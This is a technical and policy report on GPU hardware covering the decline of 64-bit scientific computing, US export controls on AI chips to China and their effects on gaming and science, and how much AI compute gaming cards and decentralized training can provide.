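The V100's memory and link speeds come from NVIDIA's datasheet (NVIDIA, 2019). For the H100, NVIDIA publishes totals for a server with eight chips, so the table shows one-eighth of each total. The table excludes speeds NVIDIA advertises, up to twice as high, that apply only when half the parameters in a matrix are zero. The Rubin speeds are based on NVIDIA's figures for a rack of 72 chips. Its preliminary figures for an eight-chip server are slightly higher, at 22 terabytes per second for memory and 3.6 for links.

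Processor speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose about 2,500-fold from the GTX 580 to Rubin, but 64-bit speed rose only 165-fold and memory speed only 100-fold. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about a fifth of the H100's 16-bit speed and half its memory speed, but only a seventh of its speed in exchanging data with other chips. Gaming cards are therefore weakest when many chips have to train one model together.

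### The loss of 64-bit speed

NVIDIA had cut 64-bit speed once before, from 1.68 trillion operations per second on the K40 data-center card to 0.21 trillion on the later M40. The P100 raised it to 5.3 trillion in 2016. The drop from the B200 to the B300 was larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 40 trillion for the B200 and 1.39 trillion for the B300, both slightly above the figures in the table.

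The B300 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the RTX 5090, a gaming card. NVIDIA says the gaming chip has a few 64-bit units only so that programs that use 64-bit numbers run correctly. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, so NVIDIA probably removed 64-bit units to make room for more 4-bit hardware. Rubin is much faster at 64-bit arithmetic than the B300 but only half as fast as the H100.

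The effect on a simulation depends on how much arithmetic it does for each number it reads. A 64-bit number takes up 8 bytes, so the B300 can read a trillion of them per second, but it can perform only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations in that time. Arithmetic speed therefore limits any program that does more than about one operation per number. That threshold is about 14 operations on Rubin and 69 on the V100. A program that only adds two long lists of numbers would lose nothing, and it would run faster on newer chips because AI companies have paid for faster memory.

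Scientists now have less influence over these choices than when NVIDIA added 64-bit hardware at their request. Yazdanbakhsh writes that the industry's plans favor AI even at the expense of traditional high-performance computing. Supercomputing researchers Jack Dongarra and Daniel Reed have argued that scientists buy too few chips to influence a market that cloud companies dominate. They want governments to pay for prototypes that engineers and scientists design together.

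### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Software can build an accurate multiplication out of several less accurate ones. The best-known method for matrices is the Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It works like multiplying four-digit numbers on a calculator that accepts only two digits at a time. To find 1,234 × 5,678, split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts as 6,720,000
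- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which counts as 284,000
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The total, 7,006,652, is exactly right. The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It splits each one into several matrices of short numbers, multiplies these on the fast low-precision units, and adds the results at higher precision.

If each piece holds 7 binary digits, a 64-bit number needs 8 pieces. Multiplying every pair of pieces would take 64 matrix multiplications, but the scheme can skip those too small to affect the result, which leaves 36. A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, and dividing by 36 gives 125 trillion, more than three times its real 64-bit speed. This estimate ignores the time needed to split the matrices and add up the results.

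NVIDIA lists Rubin at 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second with emulation and 33 trillion without it. Rubin can perform only 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, so the emulation must mainly use its units for low-precision floating-point numbers.

The scheme's accuracy depends on the data. It scales each row of a matrix according to its largest number, so smaller numbers keep fewer digits. With 8 pieces, a number a million times smaller than the largest keeps about 11 decimal digits instead of 16. Using 11 pieces would restore the missing digits but take 66 multiplications instead of 36. Many calculations do not need the extra digits. Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota tested the method on simulations of quantum circuits, which ran up to 4.3 times as fast as with ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and were just as accurate.

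The more serious limitation is that this kind of emulation speeds up only matrix multiplication. If a simulation spends half its time multiplying matrices, a sixfold speedup of that work makes the whole program only 1.7 times as fast.

### Chips still built for science

Some manufacturers still make chips with fast 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI300A, the processor in the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, can perform about 120 trillion 64-bit operations per second on matrices, nearly twice as many as the H100. NVIDIA promotes a four-chip version of Rubin for scientific simulation.

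These chips are also good at AI. The MI300A's 16-bit speed is close to the H100's, and it has HBM and fast links. Supercomputer centers have many kinds of users, who increasingly want to run AI, so they need more flexible chips than those in a simulation machine as specialized as Anton, which would be no use for AI.

### What the industries still share

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) first reached the market on a gaming card, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X of 2015. Games benefited from the extra speed, but gaming cards have since largely gone back to ordinary graphics memory, which was cheaper and kept improving. NVIDIA used HBM in its P100 in 2016, and Google used it in its TPU in 2017. HBM now goes mainly into AI processors. The companies that make it, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also make memory for phones, personal computers and gaming cards, so large AI orders can cause shortages elsewhere.

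Tensor cores moved from data centers to games. Peddie (2025), in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*, describes gaming cards using them to predict missing pixels and generate extra frames. A game can draw a small image and use a neural network to enlarge it, which takes less work than drawing the large image. The RTX 5090 has 680 tensor cores, more than the V100, although the two chips' cores are from different generations.

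The tools and processes used to make these chips have separated much less than the chips themselves. The B200 and the RTX 5090 both come from TSMC's 4-nanometer family of processes. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on these chips and on phone processors. Chip designers in every market use software from a few companies, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Packaging is more specialized. NVIDIA's data-center chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS, which joins the processor and its HBM on a common base, while gaming cards with ordinary graphics memory do not need it.

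| Layer | Can AI be told apart from games? | Can AI be told apart from science? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | No | No |
| Lithography and chip factories | No | No |
| Memory | Mostly: HBM for AI, graphics memory for games | No: both use HBM |
| Packaging | Mostly | No |
| Matrix units | Only by their number and speed | No |
| Links between chips | Yes | No |
| 64-bit units | No: both can have very few | Sometimes: a chip with very few is a poor choice for science |

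A restriction on chips with HBM and fast links would spare nearly all gaming cards but affect most new supercomputers. An exemption for chips with fast 64-bit arithmetic, meant to protect scientific computing, would also cover the H100 and the MI300A, which can both train large AI models. Restrictions on lithography machines or advanced factories would affect AI, gaming and scientific chips. Gaming card makers could add faster links or memory if buyers wanted them, so a legal definition of an AI chip has to cover future designs.

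## Export controls on AI chips and their effects on games and science, 2015 to 2026

The United States has made the largest attempt so far to restrict AI chips while sparing other computing. Since 2022 it has required licenses to export the fastest AI chips to China, and it has changed how it defines those chips several times. Chinese gamers lost access to the fastest gaming cards but could usually buy versions nearly as good for games. Chinese scientists probably lost more, and scientific computing was the first target.

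### From supercomputers to AI chips

In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. That February it had put four Chinese organizations on its Entity List, whose members need a license to receive American goods. They were the military university that built Tianhe-2 and Tianhe-1A, and the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, quoted the reason in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022): American officials believed that the two machines, which used American processors, contributed to work on nuclear explosives.

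Despite the refusal, Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors, became the world's fastest in 2016. The United States added five more Chinese supercomputing organizations to its Entity List in 2019 and seven in 2021, including the processor designer Phytium.

The October 2022 rule applied to China as a whole and covered AI chips as well as supercomputers. A chip needed a license if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800. BIS evidently chose these thresholds to include NVIDIA's A100 data-center chip of 2020, which has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992.

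The link condition kept gaming cards outside the controls. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, scored more than 4,800 but exchanges data with the rest of the computer at only about 64 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA could also slow a data-center chip's links to other chips without slowing its arithmetic. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how NVIDIA did this with the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 matched the H100's speed in AI arithmetic, which was more than three times the controls' limit, but it needed no license because its links were too slow for the controls to apply.

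The A800's slower links delay AI training only slightly. When eight GPUs split a large language model through tensor parallelism, each might send 25 gigabytes per training step. That takes 0.08 seconds at the A100's speed of 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, and 0.125 seconds at the A800's 200. Engineers can often offset part of this delay by having the GPUs compute during the transfer.

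### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a condition for its export controls, so the A800 and H800 then needed licenses. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to fit under the new limits, she was "going to control it the very next day."

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two measures, which some treaty proposals have since borrowed. The first is total processing performance (TPP), a tidier version of the 2022 score:

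TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

The RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 660 × 8, or about 5,280. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion, so its TPP is about 16,000. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. These two chips score the same at 8 and 16 bits, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

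Export controls can cover scientific chips even if they have no AI features, because total processing performance (TPP) multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length. A chip that performs 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second would reach the 4,800 threshold. AMD's MI300A supercomputer processor performs about 120 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 7,700 from 64-bit arithmetic alone.

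The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a density of nearly 20. If NVIDIA cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 4,000, below the main limit, but still a density of nearly 20.

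The table shows what the 2023 rule required for exports to China:

| Performance of the chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | Notice to BIS |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License | Nothing |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS | Nothing |
| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS | Nothing |

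BIS would normally deny the licenses. A company that gave notice had to wait 25 days while officials decided whether to object.

NVIDIA designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside the limits in the last two rows. The rules no longer restricted link speed, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100. Its memory was also slightly faster than the H100's. The H20 was poor for training but good for generating text, which depends mostly on memory speed.

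### Why the rule depends on marketing

Without special treatment, the lower limits would have covered many ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 4080, the next card down from the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8, so it would have needed a license. BIS said it wanted to keep the rule from covering more and more gaming chips as they improved.

Gaming and data-center cards were hard to define by technical features alone because they can contain the same chip. NVIDIA's L40, a data-center card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, a gaming card. But manufacturers already sold the two kinds under different names, at different prices and with different terms, so an exporter could usually tell which category a product belonged to. NVIDIA's license for its gaming drivers, for example, had barred most use in data centers since 2017, with an exception for cryptocurrency mining.

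The drawback of relying on marketing is that buyers may not intend to use a chip as the seller does. BIS kept the limit of 4,800 for gaming cards too, presumably for this reason, and asked the public for a better definition.

It also asked for chips that could not work together in large numbers, which it might then exempt. In its example, a product with up to 256 AI accelerators would have fast internal links but could exchange only 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside. The gradients for a model the size of GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If two such products each trained a copy of the model, they would need almost six minutes to combine their gradients after every step, and a large group of products would need nearly twelve. Developers could reduce the delay by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often. A limit like this would affect large simulations in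 much the same way.

### Gaming cards in China

The RTX 4090 was the first gaming card that the controls covered, according to PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China*. The 2022 rule had separated games from AI fairly cleanly by link speed, but NVIDIA's redesigned chips had made that rule ineffective. By closing this gap, BIS brought in a card whose links were too slow for large-scale training. NVIDIA told investors that it could not count on getting permission to sell the RTX 4090 in China, and it began making slower versions of its best gaming cards for Chinese buyers:

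| Card | Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660 (8-bit) | 5,280 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| RTX 4090D | 590 (8-bit) | 4,700 | Made for China |
| RTX 5090 | 1,680 (4-bit) | 6,720 | Restricted from its release |
| RTX 5090D | 1,190 (4-bit) | 4,750 | Made for China, then blocked by the US |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 1,190 (4-bit) | 4,750 | On sale from August 2025, banned by China in May 2026 |
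| RTX 5080 | 900 (4-bit) | 3,600 | No US restriction |

NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D by switching off about a ninth of the RTX 4090's cores, and kept the list price in China at 12,999 yuan. News reports in late 2023 described shops asking far more than that for the remaining RTX 4090s, but asking prices during a rush to buy are a poor guide to the lasting effect.

The RTX 5090D V2 matched the first RTX 5090D in arithmetic speed but had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and about three-quarters of the memory speed. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times wrote that most players would see no difference from the RTX 5090 at 4K resolution. The card was less reliable at 8K and noticeably worse for training or running small AI models at home. This is close to the aim of selective slowing, which is to limit AI work while leaving games largely unaffected.

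China's government then banned the card, and customs officers began blocking imports on May 15, 2026, the last day of President Trump's visit to Beijing. The government had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, and another columnist argued that developers had been using the card to get indirect access to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips. Estimates of how much AI work gaming cards could do vary widely, but both governments treated the fastest ones as useful for more than games.

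Chinese gamers can still buy the RTX 5080. Asia Times cites reports that the RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster, and that the RTX 5080 is several times as fast as the best Chinese card. It also mentions a claim that a new card from the Chinese company Lisuan equals the RTX 4080. That claim is hard to reconcile with the RTX 5080's reported lead over Chinese cards, since the RTX 5080 is only moderately faster than the RTX 4080.

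### Ordinary processors and phones

Some ordinary processors also exceed the limits because their designers have added matrix circuits for AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 chip products and found 13 Intel Xeon server processors that appeared to require notice to BIS. Four less common products, three from Tachyum and one from Tesla, appeared to need a full license. CSET thinks BIS probably did not intend this, since BIS left general-purpose processors off its list of example chips for the AI rule.

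Manufacturers rarely publish a TPP for such processors, so CSET calculated it from the number of cores, the clock speed and the operations each core can perform per cycle. For example, a processor with 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, running at 2.9 billion cycles per second, can perform about 380 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 380 by the operations' 8-bit length gives a TPP of about 3,040, almost the same as the RTX 4080's.

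CSET expected more processors to exceed the export limits as performance improved. Intel could switch off the matrix circuits in processors for China without affecting most ordinary programs, but Chinese buyers might still move to domestic processors for fear of losing access later. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, so the company could lose far more than its sales of the restricted models.

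The United States also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. These limits are much less selective than the limits on chips, because the same machines can make processors for phones, personal computers and AI. The controls aimed to stop China at the 14- to 16-nanometer generation, but in 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor. According to CSIS, the manufacturer used older lithography machines and printed each fine pattern in several passes. This takes more time and usually ruins more chips.

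### Supercomputing centers and universities

The controls have never exempted Chinese science, so a university that wants H100s for protein research needs the same license as an AI company. The 2022 rule also requires licenses for many parts, including some foreign-made ones, if the buyer will use them in a supercomputer in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a small apartment building.

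About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure, so an AI cluster can easily count as a supercomputer even if nobody runs a simulation on it. In 2023 BIS asked the public whether its definition of a supercomputer would increasingly cover commercial data centers.

The chips NVIDIA redesigned for China were worse for science than for AI. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H800 and H20 perform about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100. The H800 matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so AI developers lost only speed in the links between chips, while scientists who needed 64-bit matrix multiplication lost more than 98% of the chip's speed. Programs that mainly move data would have slowed much less. Scientists could also still import the older V100, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5.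 It performs 7.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second, nearly eight times as many as the newer H20.

The overall harm to Chinese research is hard to measure, because Chinese centers have mostly stopped submitting their fastest machines to the international ranking of supercomputers, and they already had reasons before 2022 to build their own processors. The harm is partly deliberate for centers on the Entity List and a side effect for universities with no military work, but BIS argues that China's policy of combining civilian and military research makes them hard to tell apart.

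### Memory, the H20 and the H200

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation onwards. CSIS reports that Huawei's main AI processor still depended on HBM2E from Samsung. The control barely affects games, because gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory, but it affects processors for science. Grunewald (2026) argues in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that gaps in the memory controls are helping China catch up.

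The Biden administration's last major rule, in January 2025, went much further. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the parameters of certain AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of NVIDIA's H20 there. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) reported that the company expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. The administration later allowed the H20 again, and in January 2026 it created a way to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory.

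The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, at about 16,000 and 4,800, while the B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000. BIS's policy had been to deny nearly all applications for chips with a TPP above 4,800, so the new ceiling is more than four times as high.

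Several conditions protect American buyers. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. BIS was therefore trying to manage competition for factory capacity as well as China's access to chips. The certification covers only similar or more advanced chips, so it does little for gamers whose graphics cards are made with an older process.

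By May 2026, according to Asia Times, China had imported no H200s, because its government was urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

### Rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The 2023 rule, however, required a license to supply chips to foreign branches of Chinese companies, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

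The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100s or 220 B300s. The total includes data centers that share work over a network, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American customers. The rule also formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework.

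A limit on quantity affects small users less than a limit on each chip does. A Chinese game studio or university laboratory that rents a few dozen GPUs is far below 12 million TPP. But under the rule, 750 H100s count the same whether a Chinese company uses them to train a language model or to simulate an oil field.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Raimondo predicted in 2023 that the new limits would significantly slow China's development of frontier models. Testing this requires estimating what Chinese companies would have achieved with unlimited access to chips, and the published evidence supports only a rough estimate.

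The controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts this but argues that controls alone will largely fail. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Lim cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024, although the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed. Chinese companies would hardly have bought so many if they could have imported H100s freely.

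Chatham House argues against the controls by citing smuggling, which it describes as widespread, and better algorithms. DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and artificially generated training data. It adds that countries also benefit from using smaller models, which need fewer advanced chips.

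DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which NVIDIA could sell freely until the 2023 rule. The model therefore shows how much a skilled team could do with chips that the first rule failed to stop, which makes it weaker evidence against export controls than it first appears. American companies can also adopt more efficient methods, and they have more chips to use them on, so efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips without removing the advantage of having more.

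The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. Gregory Allen of CSIS, whom Lim quotes, wrote in early 2025 that even very strict controls could realistically keep the United States only one or two years ahead of China. That lead would disappoint people who want to keep China from building advanced AI, but it could be very useful to people who want time to prepare for a particular model.

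The controls may also speed up Chinese chip development. Huawei's AI chips gained customers as NVIDIA's became harder to get, and in 2024 the Chinese government put another $47.5 billion into its main semiconductor fund. This effect is hard to separate from that of older policy, since China was subsidizing its chip industry before the controls.

China's reluctance to import H200s makes recent events harder to interpret. American rules might have allowed Chinese companies to obtain far more computing power from early 2026 than they did, so the Chinese government now shares responsibility for any shortage. The rule on rented computing is too new to have had an effect, because data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

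## AI computing power in gaming hardware, 2018 to 2026

American export controls did not restrict most gaming cards, and a rule aimed only at data-center chips would not restrict them either. Under such a rule, people could still use one good gaming card to run a fairly capable model and adapt it to a new purpose. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of cards working together, which gaming cards do badly.

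### How many cards there are

The best public evidence of what hardware gamers own is a monthly survey by Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. In November 2026 the most common graphics card was NVIDIA's RTX 5070, which has 12 gigabytes of memory, but only 3.68% of surveyed computers had one (TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*). About 35% of the computers had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21% had 12, 17% had 16 and 2.3% had 24, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

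Valve publishes these figures as shares, so the number of cards has to be estimated. Steam had about 132 million monthly users in 2021. If each had one computer and the November 2026 shares applied, about 3 million would have a 24-gigabyte card and 23 million a 16-gigabyte one. The 16-gigabyte estimate is probably too high. HotHardware suspected that an earlier 16-gigabyte share of 25.9% included many computers without a separate graphics card, which use ordinary memory for graphics. The later drop to 17% may not reflect a change in what people own, because Valve probably began sorting graphics memory differently in November (GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie*).

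If there were 10 million top gaming cards, which is a generous assumption, they would equal about 2 million H100s on paper, because the RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the H100's 16-bit speed. That is slightly more than OpenAI's computing power and about 13% of the total for the world's main AI chips in late 2025, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, rates gaming cards higher because it counts their fast 4-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the same cards would equal 4.2 million H100s.

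### Why the total misleads

The combined speed of gaming cards doesn't account for how little memory each card has. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, while the H100 usually has 80. A standard training program needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that guide the updates. An RTX 5090 could hold a model of at most 2 billion parameters during training. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, so storing it this way would take 336 RTX 5090s or 135 H100s, before counting intermediate results.

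Home internet connections are an even bigger obstacle. Epoch AI puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second. If every participant held a full copy of a model the size of V3 and exchanged 32-bit gradients after each step, one exchange would take about 8 days. With 235,000 steps, training would last more than 5,000 years.

The cards also belong to millions of people, who switch them off, play games on them and may send false results by accident or on purpose. Epoch AI considers these problems solvable with enough engineering. But electricity would be expensive. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so 10 million would draw 5.75 gigawatts, about four times as much as 2 million H100s.

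A company could avoid slow home internet connections by putting thousands of gaming cards in one building. NVIDIA's driver license bars most data-center use, but this would deter an ordinary business more than a government or a smuggler.

### Running a model on one card

One person can still run a model at home despite these problems. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Anyone can download the parameters of an open, or open-weight, model.

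Epoch AI first worked out how large a model would fit in a graphics card's memory. Each parameter, rounded to about 4 bits, takes up 0.54 bytes on average, including some overhead. Keeping track of 8,000 tokens of text takes about 6.6 gibibytes more, and the software takes about 2. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) This leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090.

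The researchers then fitted trend lines to the best scores of these small models and of the leading models on four measures, and calculated the average time between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
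| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% when it came out seven months earlier.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since it is based on people's choices rather than a fixed set of questions. Long answers also leave less memory for the model. An answer of 20,000 tokens, typical of some reasoning models, takes up about 15 gibibytes, which lowers the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

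According to a newer comparison, the best open models of any size have been only about four months behind the best models overall since January 2026, but most of the leading open models are far too large for a gaming card. Epoch AI's data include one that would fit, a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash released in February 2026. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, while OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The margins of error overlap, but the scores suggest that the lag for models that fit on a gaming card was still near the upper end of the 2025 range.

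The lag would probably grow if governments restricted data-center chips. Developers train open models in data centers and often improve small models by training them to imitate larger ones. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, but new ones would arrive more slowly.

### Adapting a model

A single card can also be enough to adapt an existing model. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million entries, the added matrices could be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,000 entries together, less than 1% as many. Only these added numbers need gradients and running averages. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which leaves almost half of an RTX 5090's memory for everything else.

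Teaching a model to reason takes more computing power, but suits scattered machines better than ordinary training does. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The machines that write the attempts can use a version of the model a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for every update. In its 2025 INTELLECT-2 project, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to adapt a 32-billion-parameter model this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines writing the attempts used four times as much computing power as those training the model. About 80% of the work could therefore go to computers with slow connections.

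### Folding@home as a precedent

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, uses people's computers to simulate proteins. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. In 100 days at that speed, it could have performed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 and about 4% of its estimate for Grok 4.

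On paper, however, about 2,400 H100s can match Folding@home's peak speed, and the 10 million gaming cards in the example above are more than 800 times as fast. Gaming cards were slower in 2020, but the comparison still suggests that even a very popular project may attract only a small share of home computing. Folding@home's work was also easier to divide than AI training. Each computer could simulate its own piece for hours without data from the others, whereas computers training one model have to keep combining their results.

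### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across several of their own data centers and communities that train over the internet. Both need to send less data, but only the communities could make much use of gaming cards.

The simplest way to send less data is to exchange results less often. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023), each participant can take up to 500 training steps before combining its changes with everyone else's. Between exchanges, the copies of the model drift apart. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and that 10,000 copies might need six times as much computing power as ordinary training for the same result. With that sixfold penalty, 100 days at Folding@home's peak would equal only 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training.

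In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues combined this approach with heavy compression to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so each group of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

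Each 20-minute period of training was reportedly followed by only 70 seconds of communication, over connections of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Downloading updates from 19 other participants would take about ten minutes. The actual connections may have been faster, or some transfers may have overlapped with training.

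The finished model, Covenant-72B, did better than Meta's Llama 2 70B on two of seven tests and worse on the other five. Meta had trained Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on almost twice as much text. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200 data-center GPUs, so it was not a home-computing project.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came much closer to using gaming hardware. They trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days in May and June 2026. They used pipeline parallelism, dividing the layers into seven stages. Passing 4,096 tokens from one stage to the next would normally mean sending 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. They designed the model to send 100 times less data. Several machines held copies of each stage and averaged a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps,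 which is 400 times less data than averaging all of them after every step.

The efficiency figures below are not directly comparable. The first two are the share of time the GPUs spent on training instead of communication. The third is the amount of text processed relative to the cards' rated speed, compared with the same ratio for an H100 cluster.

| Training run | Parameters | Computation | Hardware | Efficiency |
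|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | 82% of time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 94.5% of time |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | Up to about 60 outside machines at a time, plus the company's own | 63% of an H100 cluster |

Nous Research's Consilience run trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens in 2025, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B and 16,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

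In the Pluralis run, 55% of the outside machines had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had professional or data-center cards. The company's own machines handled the whole first and last stages, about 30% of the total rated speed, and part of every other stage. Together, the machines had the rated speed of about 40 H100s. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data center, where 25 H100s could have done the same work in the same time.

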